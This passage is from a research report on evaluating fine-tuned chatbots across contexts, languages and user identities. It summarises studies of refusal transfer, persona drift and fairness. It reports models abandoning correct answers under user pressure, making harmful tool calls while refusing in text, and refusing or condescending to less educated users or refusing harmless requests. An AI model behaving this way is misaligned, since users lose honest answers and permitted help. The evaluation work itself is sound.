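This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change how a model behaves by default. But a classifier can spot sarcasm or rhyme much more easily than sound judgement, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based scoring may introduce bias. The test also counts every persona that persists as a success, even though a sarcastic assistant ought to comply if a grieving user asks it to be serious. A tester therefore has to decide which requests should change the behaviour.

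### New topics and new conversation partners

Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, looked at topics and conversation partners separately. They fine-tuned a Llama model on about 80% of a set of 5,660 film dialogues and had it write conversations between pairs of characters. Some pairs were familiar, such as Harry and Sally from the same film, and others were unlikely, such as Harry and Superman. Topics could also be familiar or unfamiliar to a character, such as love or war for Harry. A second model read each dialogue and tried to pick the speaker's biography from three similar ones, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

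Accuracy barely changed with the topic, at 0.566 for familiar topics and 0.561 for unfamiliar ones. It changed much more with the partner, from 0.703 for familiar pairs to 0.496 for unfamiliar ones. Human judges were less accurate overall but showed the same pattern, at 0.497 and 0.373.

The score measures how recognisable a character is, not how good the conversation is. A character who sensibly adapts to a strange partner may become harder to recognise, and the judging model may have learned famous film pairs in training. The partners were characters voiced by the same model, so the experiment provides little evidence about real users. It still suggests that a tester who varies only the subject of the conversation could miss a large effect.

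Topic can matter more when it changes what the user wants from the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of three general-purpose chatbots in their normal manner with their activity in a wide range of roles. They used the difference as a scale to measure how far the chatbots moved from their normal manner during conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to their normal manner in coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness.

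The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A single message, such as one that accused the model of "still hedging", can therefore move a model a long way. In a separate experiment, models that had moved further from their normal manner tended to give more harmful replies on the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

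### What happens over many turns

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned killing themselves, but break its safety rules much later in the same conversation. A test that scores only the first reply would miss the later failure.

Single-turn tests would understate the risk even if the model did not get worse as a conversation went on. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 20 replies is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, therefore reports both how often the final reply fails and how often at least one reply does.

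Models often get worse at following instructions as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose models, each in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns, using style and format instructions taken from real chats. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when users gave one instruction at the start, by 38% when they gave three at once, and by 63% when they added instructions over time. When a user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, so the length of the conversation can't be the only cause.

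Models also gradually stop playing characters they have been assigned. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to give seven models fictional characters and kept the conversations going for over 100 rounds. The models lost their characters faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked about the character's life. They drifted back to their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic. Because some of the characters had been more willing to answer unsafe requests, the models refused more of these requests later on. Similarly, a tutor instructed to teach by asking questions might start giving the answers.

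If fine-tuning changes a model's default behaviour, the new behaviour may last longer. *Point of Order* (2025), in which models simulated speakers at civic meetings, provides some evidence for this. A classifier's accuracy in identifying the speaker shifted between early and late turns by an average of 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. But fine-tuning reduced the shift in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

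Training on single exchanges can also leave a model weak in conversation, as the LIMA researchers found before they added their 30 dialogues. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same self-contained requests on their own and at the end of conversations of up to eight user turns. When its replies were compared with a stronger model's, a model fine-tuned mostly on single exchanges scored 23.9 on the isolated requests and 10.0 in conversation. After further training on 10,000 synthetic conversations, it scored 25.1 and 24.1. However, its score fell from 81.3 to 76.7 on a test of following instructions and from 66.7 to 61.4 on a knowledge test.

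To avoid the expense of running a new long conversation for every test question, Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated each long dialogue once, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points (starting with an empty history), and added every test question at each point. A developer could do the same with a fine-tuned model, provided that model wrote the earlier replies. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, models followed early instructions at least as well in longer conversations as in shorter ones. But the test supplied earlier replies that obeyed the instructions, so the models had good examples to copy. In real use, a model's own mistakes remain in the conversation.

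One way to report the decline is as a slope. In *IHBench* (2026), the log-odds of fulfilling the task fell by an average of 0.030 per turn across 26 configurations of voice models. At that rate, a model that started at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to about 69% after 20 turns (odds of 4 × e^(−0.6) ≈ 2.2 to 1). It is better to show the success rate at each conversation length as well, because a slope assumes a steady decline, and accuracy in the experiments of Canaverde and colleagues dropped suddenly when new instructions arrived.

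Short tests may not detect any of this. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, found no reliable difference in overall scores between conversations of 5 or 6 turns and those of 7 to 11. But it included only 38 of the longer conversations, and one measure did decline as conversations went on.

### When the model can act

A model with tools can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They posed each request as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools and a more insistent or manipulative user. They then used fixed rules to flag unsafe actions, such as opening protected patient data.

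In chat, Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests. When it had tools and no added pressure, it took an unsafe action on 150 of those 289, or 52%. The rate for the other four models ranged from 10% to 29%. Pressure raised the rate for two of the five models, left it unchanged for two and lowered it slightly for one. These were general-purpose models, so the figures may not carry over to a model tuned on a small corpus, but a developer who trains only on written refusals still has reason to worry that the model will refuse a request in chat and act unsafely on it when given tools.

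A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still make the harmful tool call in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of models' harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal. Training models to refuse in text sometimes reduced harmful calls too, but it could also reduce tool use on harmless requests. One model's rate of tool use on harmless requests fell to 80.7%, and two others stopped using the tool for them.

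A low rate of unsafe actions may also mean only that the model seldom uses tools. Command R had the lowest rate in the tests by Gupta and colleagues partly because it called a tool for just 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. A tester therefore also needs to know how often the model uses tools when it should.

The system prompt can also change the model's behaviour. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), adding safety reminders to the system prompt raised GPT-5.2's rate of safe tool use from 31% to 73%. A result obtained with a cautious system prompt may therefore not hold for a customer who writes a different one.

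### Building a grid of contexts

A developer can bring these factors together in a grid. Suppose the target behaviour is to recognise a possible emergency and direct the user to urgent help. Each factor needs cases where the behaviour should appear and cases where it should not:

| Factor | Settings | Should appear | Should not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | none; training prompt; a customer's prompt; an unrelated persona | A pharmacy app user reports chest pain | A novelist wants dialogue for a character with chest pain |
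| Topic | health; cooking; grief; coding | Someone following a recipe says their tongue is swelling | Someone asks how long to boil an egg |
| Length | turns 1, 5, 10 and 20 | Symptoms first come up at turn 20 | At turn 20, the user asks about parking at the clinic |
| Pressure | none; one objection; repeated objections | A user with symptoms insists on not seeing a doctor | A healthy user keeps asking for a shorter meal plan |
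| Tools | none; appointment booking | The only free appointment is next week | The user wants to move a routine eye test |

Testing every combination of settings would take 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 384 cells, and how many a developer can run depends on the number of conversations each cell needs. Starting from one ordinary setting and changing one factor at a time takes only 13 cells. This plan will miss failures that arise only when factors combine, so the developer should also test the combinations that real users will meet and a few that look risky, such as a long, emotional conversation in which the model can use tools.

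The evaluation should test both the starting model and the tuned model in every cell, using the same test items wherever possible. In long conversations, each model should write its own earlier replies. The results should include both models' rates for every cell and highlight the tuned model's worst cell, because an average over the grid has the same weakness as the narrowness score.

Cases where the behaviour should not appear need to be scored separately, because a model that tells everyone to call an ambulance would pass every case where that advice is needed. OpenAI checked for a similar side effect when it gave ChatGPT notes on safety-relevant points from a user's earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the notes made no meaningful difference to which replies users preferred in everyday chats.

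If the behaviour spreads too far, the developer can try mixing replies that the starting model wrote under the default prompt into the training data. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, this cut Qwen's goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 62.7%. The method suits a quirk that belongs to one persona. It could do harm with emergency advice, because it might confine the behaviour to the training prompt when users need it under every prompt.

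## Does behaviour taught in one language carry over to others?

Suppose the woman with the heart tablets now describes her chest pain in Spanish or Amharic to an assistant whose training dialogues were all in English. She needs much the same advice as before, but whether she gets it depends on how far the behaviour the model learned in English carries over to other languages. The PALMS project left that question open.

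Refusal of harmful requests is the best-measured case. A refusal is fairly easy to recognise, and most chatbot developers train their models to refuse such requests. In a typical test, researchers translate a few hundred harmful requests into many languages and count how often the model refuses. They often compare high-resource languages, such as English and French, with low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

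### Teaching refusal in English only

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this question directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages in which each item pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful reply. They started from two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had already removed. They used direct preference optimization with four training sets to make refusals more likely. The table gives the share of harmful replies to 1,400 test requests per language. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

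| Training set | Items | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All 12 languages, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |

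Training only in English prevented most harmful replies in other languages. But the result varied by language for the larger model, which gave harmful replies 2.1% of the time in Polish and 19.8% in Slovenian. Balanced training lowered that model's average across lower-resource languages from 9.06% to 0.77%. For the smaller model, English-only training did better than balanced training (3.29% against 5.98%). Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training worked best at both sizes, but their figures show this only for the larger model.

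The balanced set was also 12 times larger than the English one, so the model trained on it may have done better because it saw more languages or because it saw more examples. To separate the two, a developer could train one model on 2,889 English items and another on 2,889 items spread over all 12 languages, about 240 in each.

In one set of runs, the researchers did hold the quantity constant and trained the smaller model on each language separately. English training worked best. Averaged over all 12 test languages, the model gave harmful replies 2.5% of the time after English training and 20.8% after Latvian training. The Latvian-trained model gave harmful replies to 35% of English requests. Training in one language also helped with related languages. After training in Czech, the rate in Polish was 3.9%.

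*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models to reason, which is a different kind of behaviour, and found that English was often not the best language to train in. Of the languages other than Chinese, Bengali gave two Qwen models the largest improvement in Chinese. Low-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu benefited more from their own data and less from other languages.

The RefusEU results also call for caution because the Llama models had learned to refuse before someone removed the behaviour, so the new training may have revived it. A behaviour that the model never had might carry over less to other languages.

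### Replies in the wrong language

After English-only training, the smaller model often failed to reply in the user's language, which weakens its good result. In the lower-resource languages it used the user's language only 47.3% of the time on average, and in Slovak 23.4%. After balanced training, the average was 70.3%. The ordinary version of the same model, with its refusals intact, almost always replied in the user's language, as did the 70-billion-parameter model after nearly every kind of training.

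If a reply passes only when it is harmless and in the user's language, the averages give a range for the pass rate rather than an exact figure, because they don't show how often the two failures occurred together. The range is 44.0% (47.3 − 3.3) to 47.3% after English-only training and 64.3% to 70.3% after balanced training. By this standard, balanced training was better for the smaller model as well.

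A model that looks very safe can have the same fault. In tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful replies no more than 2% of the time in any language. But it nearly always refused with the same English sentence, and only 14% of its replies to requests in lower-resource languages were in the right language. A refusal in English may be tolerable when the user wants help with a fraud, but it would be useless to someone with chest pain who can't read English.

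The RefusEU experiment did not count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have achieved a perfect score. This omission is important because the preferred reply in every training item is a refusal.

### The gap across 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three general-purpose models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), not models tuned on a small corpus. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each of 23 languages. They classed languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, as high-resource and those that make up less than 0.1% as low-resource.

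On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The drop varied by model, with Gemma refusing 70.3% in low-resource languages and Qwen 28.8%. The models refused 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they weren't simply failing to follow instructions or refusing at random.

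Aziz and colleagues subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones and call the result selectivity. The need for it is clear from Qwen's results in two languages:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 13.9 points |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 3.7 points |

Qwen hardly distinguished between harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba, although it would seem nearly twice as safe in that language if only harmful requests were counted. The same measure works for other behaviours, such as sending people to a doctor.

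### Does the model still register the harm?

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and still not refused. The two failures look the same in the output, but they probably need different fixes.

Aziz and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity to tell them apart. At a chosen layer (one of the stages through which a model processes text), they recorded the activity at the end of each prompt x as a list of numbers, h(x). They averaged these lists over harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, then over harmless prompts, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction, v. The score of any new prompt is

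s(x) = h(x) · v,

which is high if the model's activity resembles its activity on harmful prompts.

They then scored prompts in the other languages and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including several in which the model rarely refused.

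The scores in low-resource languages were lower overall, however. In an invented example, a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 6. Harmless and harmful prompts score about 2 and 8 in English, but about 1 and 5 in Swahili. The model still separates the two kinds of prompt in Swahili, but the harmful ones score too low to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the activity along v. This restored refusals in many cases, but not all, and prompts in low-resource languages needed a larger boost.

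Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, published a more pessimistic result in August. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They too took the difference between the average activity on harmful and harmless prompts, once for English (r_en) and once for each African language (r_ℓ). Then they calculated how much of the English difference remained:

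retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

It was below 10% for nearly every combination of model and language, and sometimes negative. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety learned in English hardly carries over to these languages.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. If harmful and harmless prompts are 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Hausa, the retained component is 10%. But if the prompts within each group vary by only a tenth of a unit, the groups are still easy to tell apart and the AUC is close to 1. So a small retained component doesn't rule out that the model detects the harm.

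Negative values are harder to reconcile, because they mean harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues report −7.4% for Amharic in Llama, whereas Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance in all their low-resource languages, including Amharic. The two studies used different prompts. Aziz and colleagues also based their direction on ten languages and chose the layer with the greatest influence on refusal in each model. Oppong and colleagues based theirs on English alone and took their main measurements at layer 16 throughout.

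The choice of layer may matter a lot. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that the refusal signal for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, most resembled the English signal at a later layer than the one that worked best for English. Measuring at a single fixed layer could miss this resemblance.

Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence that the information is often present, since they changed the models' activity and saw the behaviour change. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and warn that their measurements may be distorted because models break Amharic words into many fragments. Even when the information is present, it may not be usable in every language. Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.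 Strengthening the English refusal signal reduced the rate to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova tested only one model and had to rely on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the machine translations.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to which languages will have problems. Ivanova's model complied with 61.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, which has 47 million native speakers, compared with about 8 million for Tajik and about 5 million for Belarusian.

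### Remedies and their costs

If a model detects that a prompt is harmful but doesn't refuse it, a few examples in the prompt's language may be enough to correct this. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier on the models' internal activity and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each low-resource language. The system strengthens the refusal signal when the classifier labels a prompt harmful and suppresses it when the label is harmless, without changing the models' weights.

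Across the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Average selectivity, the gap between these two rates, rose from about 34 points to 54.5. The local examples were essential for Llama, whose selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 points when the researchers calibrated only on high-resource languages. In about two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly labelled the prompt as harmful, but the model still didn't refuse. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which a developer who rents a model through an online service may not have.

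Another remedy is to produce much more training data. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) did this with templates in *How I Aligned Your Model*. A simple example would be "How do I break into ___?", which is harmful if the blank holds "my neighbour's house" and harmless if it holds "the publishing industry". They translated such templates and filled the blanks in each language, sometimes with local people, organisations or events. The harmful and harmless versions share most of their wording, so a model can't distinguish them by the phrase "break into".

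They expanded 2,500 English prompts into more than a million prompts in 44 languages, and kept 500 of the originals, with everything derived from them, for testing. A separate test set covers 60 languages. They trained several models on example replies and then on preferences. The table shows results on the 60-language test before training, after the first stage and after both stages, with a standard maths test alongside:

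| Model | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Harmful replies fell sharply in all three models, and almost as much in languages left out of the training. But every model got worse at maths, and Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because native or fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The corpus is hundreds of times larger than those this report mainly covers, but a developer with a few hundred dialogues could still use matched pairs.

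Translation takes fewer resources. Krasnodębska and colleagues had a second model translate ordinary writing tasks into English and translate the replies back. In lower-resource languages, the smaller Llama model's replies were more fluent and correct with translation than when it answered directly, but translation helped the larger model little. They didn't test whether translation improved refusals.

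### Tone and empathy

There is less evidence for other kinds of behaviour, and much of it comes from general-purpose chatbots. Broad features of style seem to carry over fairly well. *Personality Vector* (2025) took the changes that training on English dialogues had made to a model's weights and added them to a Korean and a Chinese model. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction.

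Finer habits may not carry over as well. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) took a model trained as a Socratic tutor and tested it in seven European languages that it had no preference training designed to cover. Its replies stayed short, but it did not reliably teach through questions. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning teaches style faster than judgement. A tester who checked only reply length would have wrongly concluded that the persona worked in all seven languages.

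The side effects of fine-tuning can carry over too. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned a model on English data and measured its compassion in English and other languages. After training on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the score fell by 23.8 points in English and 15.7 points in the other languages. After training on code, it rose by 8.3 points in English and 9.9 points in the other languages. The developer of an English corpus therefore can't assume that its unwanted effects will be limited to English.

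Empathy is hard to compare across languages because people express it differently. In *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), models were better in English than in Japanese at acknowledging feelings, reflecting them accurately and sounding warm. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of Japanese data and partly to differences in how people talk, such as the indirectness of Japanese and its use of *aizuchi*, the short sounds a listener makes to show attention. A reply that a Japanese reader would find kind might score poorly if points are given for explicit statements of sympathy. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) instead measured the user's mood over long conversations, and most models kept it higher in English than in Chinese. That measure depends less on particular phrases, but it still has to be equally accurate in both languages.

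### Honesty and advice

There is better data on honesty, including several studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages. They gave each model a user's opinion and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one not, and recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability per token. Mistral 7B favoured the agreeing reply in 28.0% of cases in high-resource languages and 52.8% in low-resource ones. In five languages that are almost absent from ordinary fine-tuning data, including Khmer and Lao, the figure was 57.2%. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones.

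Training a model for particular languages seems to help only in those languages. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, favoured agreement about 20% of the time in both the high-resource and low-resource groups, but 56.8% of the time in the five least-covered languages. The test measured which of two texts the models preferred, not what they would write for a user.

A model may also agree with a user because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated this from sycophancy by asking each factual question first without pressure and then with an objection such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They used six well-resourced languages and two sets of 100 questions. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B was most accurate in English but also abandoned the largest share of its correct answers there.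 It answered 70% of the questions correctly in English and abandoned 64% of those answers under pressure, compared with 60% and 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate than Qwen in every language and abandoned a smaller share of its correct answers in all of them except Japanese.

This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who compared well-resourced languages as a group with poorly resourced ones and tested opinions instead of facts. But it does mean that a good score for knowledge in a language is weak evidence of honesty in it. Pokharel and Agrawal also make a debatable scoring choice: they count it as a failure when a model changes a wrong answer after an objection, even though the user is right to object. The clearest evidence of sycophancy is the share of correct answers that the model gives up.

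*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts the prompts on which a model agrees with the user in one language but disagrees or stays neutral in all the others. A developer could use the same count for other behaviours. Unlike an average, it gives the developer specific failures to read and investigate.

Good advice requires the right tone, empathy and honesty, as well as facts that depend on where the user is. An English corpus might teach a model to tell people with chest pain to call 911. If that carried over unchanged into Spanish, a user in Madrid would rightly be told to seek urgent help but given the wrong number. None of the experiments above trained a model on advice in one language and scored its advice in another. The refusal results are the nearest evidence, and they suggest that developers should expect large differences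 between languages and between models.

### Choosing the test prompts

A developer can write the test prompts in several ways, and each answers a different question:

| Prompts | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, translated | Whether the language changes the result when the content stays the same | How the model copes with what speakers of that language really ask |
| Prompts that native speakers write from scratch | How the model handles natural wording and local concerns | Whether a gap between languages comes from the language or from harder questions |
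| Translated prompts with local names, places and customs | Whether local content changes the result | How the model handles concerns that the original prompts never raised |
| The same prompt in mixed languages or another script | Whether mixing or spelling changes the result | How often real users write that way |

Translated prompts are a natural starting point because they let a developer compare a model's replies to the same requests in different languages. On the test set built by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful replies to the original English prompts but gave them to 13.7% of the translations. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English, with harmful replies to 13.0% of the original prompts and 5.3% of the translations. A developer who tested only in English would have underestimated how often Olmo replied harmfully to the translations and overestimated it for Llama.

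If a bad translation turns a request for help into nonsense, we can't use the model's reply to compare its behaviour across languages, so a fluent speaker should check that each translated prompt keeps its meaning and urgency. Shah and colleagues had two bilingual speakers do this for each language. LLM judges may also be less reliable in some languages, so fluent speakers should check a sample of the scores too.

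Prompts written from scratch by native speakers avoid stiff translations and English assumptions. But results are hard to compare across languages, because Hausa writers may think of harder cases than Spanish writers do. A developer can compare the starting model and the tuned model on the same Hausa prompts to see whether fine-tuning helped Hausa speakers. Translating those prompts into English gives a second paired test, based on Hausa speakers' concerns.

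Local details don't always make a prompt harder. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, most models gave fewer harmful replies to local versions than to plain translations, but the local versions exposed different weaknesses. When the researchers changed only the details, about 45% of the failures that occurred in just one version occurred in the local one. Oppong and colleagues estimated the probability of a standard refusal at about 1% for both literal and local prompts in their four African languages, so their test could hardly have detected a difference. A local detail can also make a request more serious than the original, so someone has to label the new version afresh.

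Many people mix languages or write their own language in Latin letters. A Hindi speaker with chest pain might type "seene mein dard ho raha hai", write the same words in Devanagari, or mix in English and type "chest mein pain ho raha hai". All three messages mean that the person's chest hurts and should get the same urgent advice. Romanised Hindi has no single standard spelling, so a paired test should include several spellings, ideally from people who write this way every day.

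The tester also has to decide which language the reply should be in. Someone who mixes Hindi and English may be happy with either, or may read only one of them well. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) trained models on Korean–English conversations to choose a form of reply that suits a bilingual user. The skill carried over to Korean–Chinese users, who were not in the training data, with the share of suitable replies rising from 55.1% to 73.8% for one model and from 48.8% to 72.9% for another. An automatic language check could easily misjudge replies to bilingual users, for example by rejecting a good reply in romanised Hindi because it accepts only Devanagari script.

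## Does the model treat users differently when only the user changes?

Two people with the same chest pain can ask a model for help in the same language but give different signals about who they are. One might sign as Mary and the other as Mohammed, or one might write in full sentences while the other misspells half the words. If the model tells only the first to call an ambulance, the behaviour it learned in training doesn't extend to the second. A paired test can reveal this difference in treatment.

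### How a paired test works

1. Choose realistic requests that the training corpus doesn't contain, and write down what a good reply to each must include.
2. Make two versions of each request that differ in one user cue, such as a name.
3. Generate several replies to each version, each in a fresh conversation.
4. Score the replies without knowing which version produced them.
5. Subtract one version's score from the other's for each request, then average these differences over all requests.

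Subtracting within pairs removes the effect of difficulty, because a hard request is hard in both versions. The tester needs several replies because models partly choose their words at random. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, give the example of a user who asks for project ideas for "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes read as a field of education and sometimes as a field of engineering. Suppose it picks each reading half the time, whoever asks. Then 25% of random pairs will give a woman education and a man engineering, which looks like stereotyping, and another 25% will do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

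net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

Here the result is 25% − 25% = 0. If women got the education reading 60% of the time and men got it 40% of the time, the result would be (0.6 × 0.6) − (0.4 × 0.4) = 20%.

The tests covered only the first message of each conversation. Once the first replies differ, a real user might write different things next, and the two conversations would no longer be comparable.

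### Choosing the cue

| Cue | How to vary it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | Add "I'm 70" or a short biography | Few users introduce themselves this way |
| Name | Change it in a greeting or user profile | One name can suggest gender, race, age and religion together |
| Stored memory | Add or swap one saved note | Real accounts hold many notes that may interact |
| Dialect | Have speakers phrase the same request | An outsider's imitation may be a caricature |
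| Writing errors | Use mistakes that real writers make | Random typos don't resemble a language learner's mistakes |
| Voice | Have different people record the same words | Two speakers differ in more than one way |

Stored memory can contain much more than a name. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT's saved notes about its users, which included one user's loneliness and another's belief that marijuana helped them slow down. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), people pasted set questions into their own ChatGPT accounts with memory switched on. This makes the memories realistic, but any two accounts differ in many ways, so comparing them is no longer a paired test.

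### Stated biographies

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions were 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions. The models also answered every question without a biography, for comparison.

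On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. The evidence was weaker on SciQ, where less educated users got clearly worse answers from Claude but not from GPT-4. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country made almost no difference to GPT-4's and Llama's accuracy, but Claude was less accurate for Iranians on both question sets.

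Only Claude refused these users more often:

| | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Claude sometimes withheld answers it gave to other users. In one case it said the terminology seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they marked 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users as condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

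Developers have since replaced all three models, so these figures describe only older models. Newer research has often measured other things. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that replies to prompts in less fluent English rarely contained grammar mistakes but tended to mirror the user's vocabulary and organisation. A badly organised reply can still be accurate, so this finding doesn't show whether newer models give less fluent writers more wrong answers.

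A biography is also a weak imitation of a real user. Few people begin a science question with their schooling and home village, and doing so may lead the model to treat that background as relevant to the answer. Language models wrote many of the biographies in this experiment, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that caricature may have exaggerated the results. A biography can also hide a problem, because "I left school at 14", written in perfect English, has none of the misspellings, missing details or hesitant phrasing that a model might handle badly. Natural wording includes these features, and tests with real speakers of different dialects don't rely on imitation.

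### Names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a chatbot is fair to the person using it, rather than to people it describes or ranks. They took 1.1 million first messages from ChatGPT conversations, grouped them into 66 tasks such as writing a story, and generated replies for users with different first names. The names were typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each pair of replies reflected a harmful stereotype.

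In a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when it was asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o's ratings of GPT-4o-mini's replies showed no significant difference in quality by gender or race.

GPT-4o-mini stereotyped about twice as often when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written, though the tasks with the most stereotyping were largely the same. A developer should therefore supply names in the same way as the finished product will. Biases were also roughly 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning than in the final models, which suggests that a developer's own fine-tuning could change the result too.

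When GPT-4o, the judge, was told which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even after the researchers swapped the labels. They fixed this by hiding the labels and instructing it to match each reply to the group whose stereotype it would fit. Its ratings then correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names.

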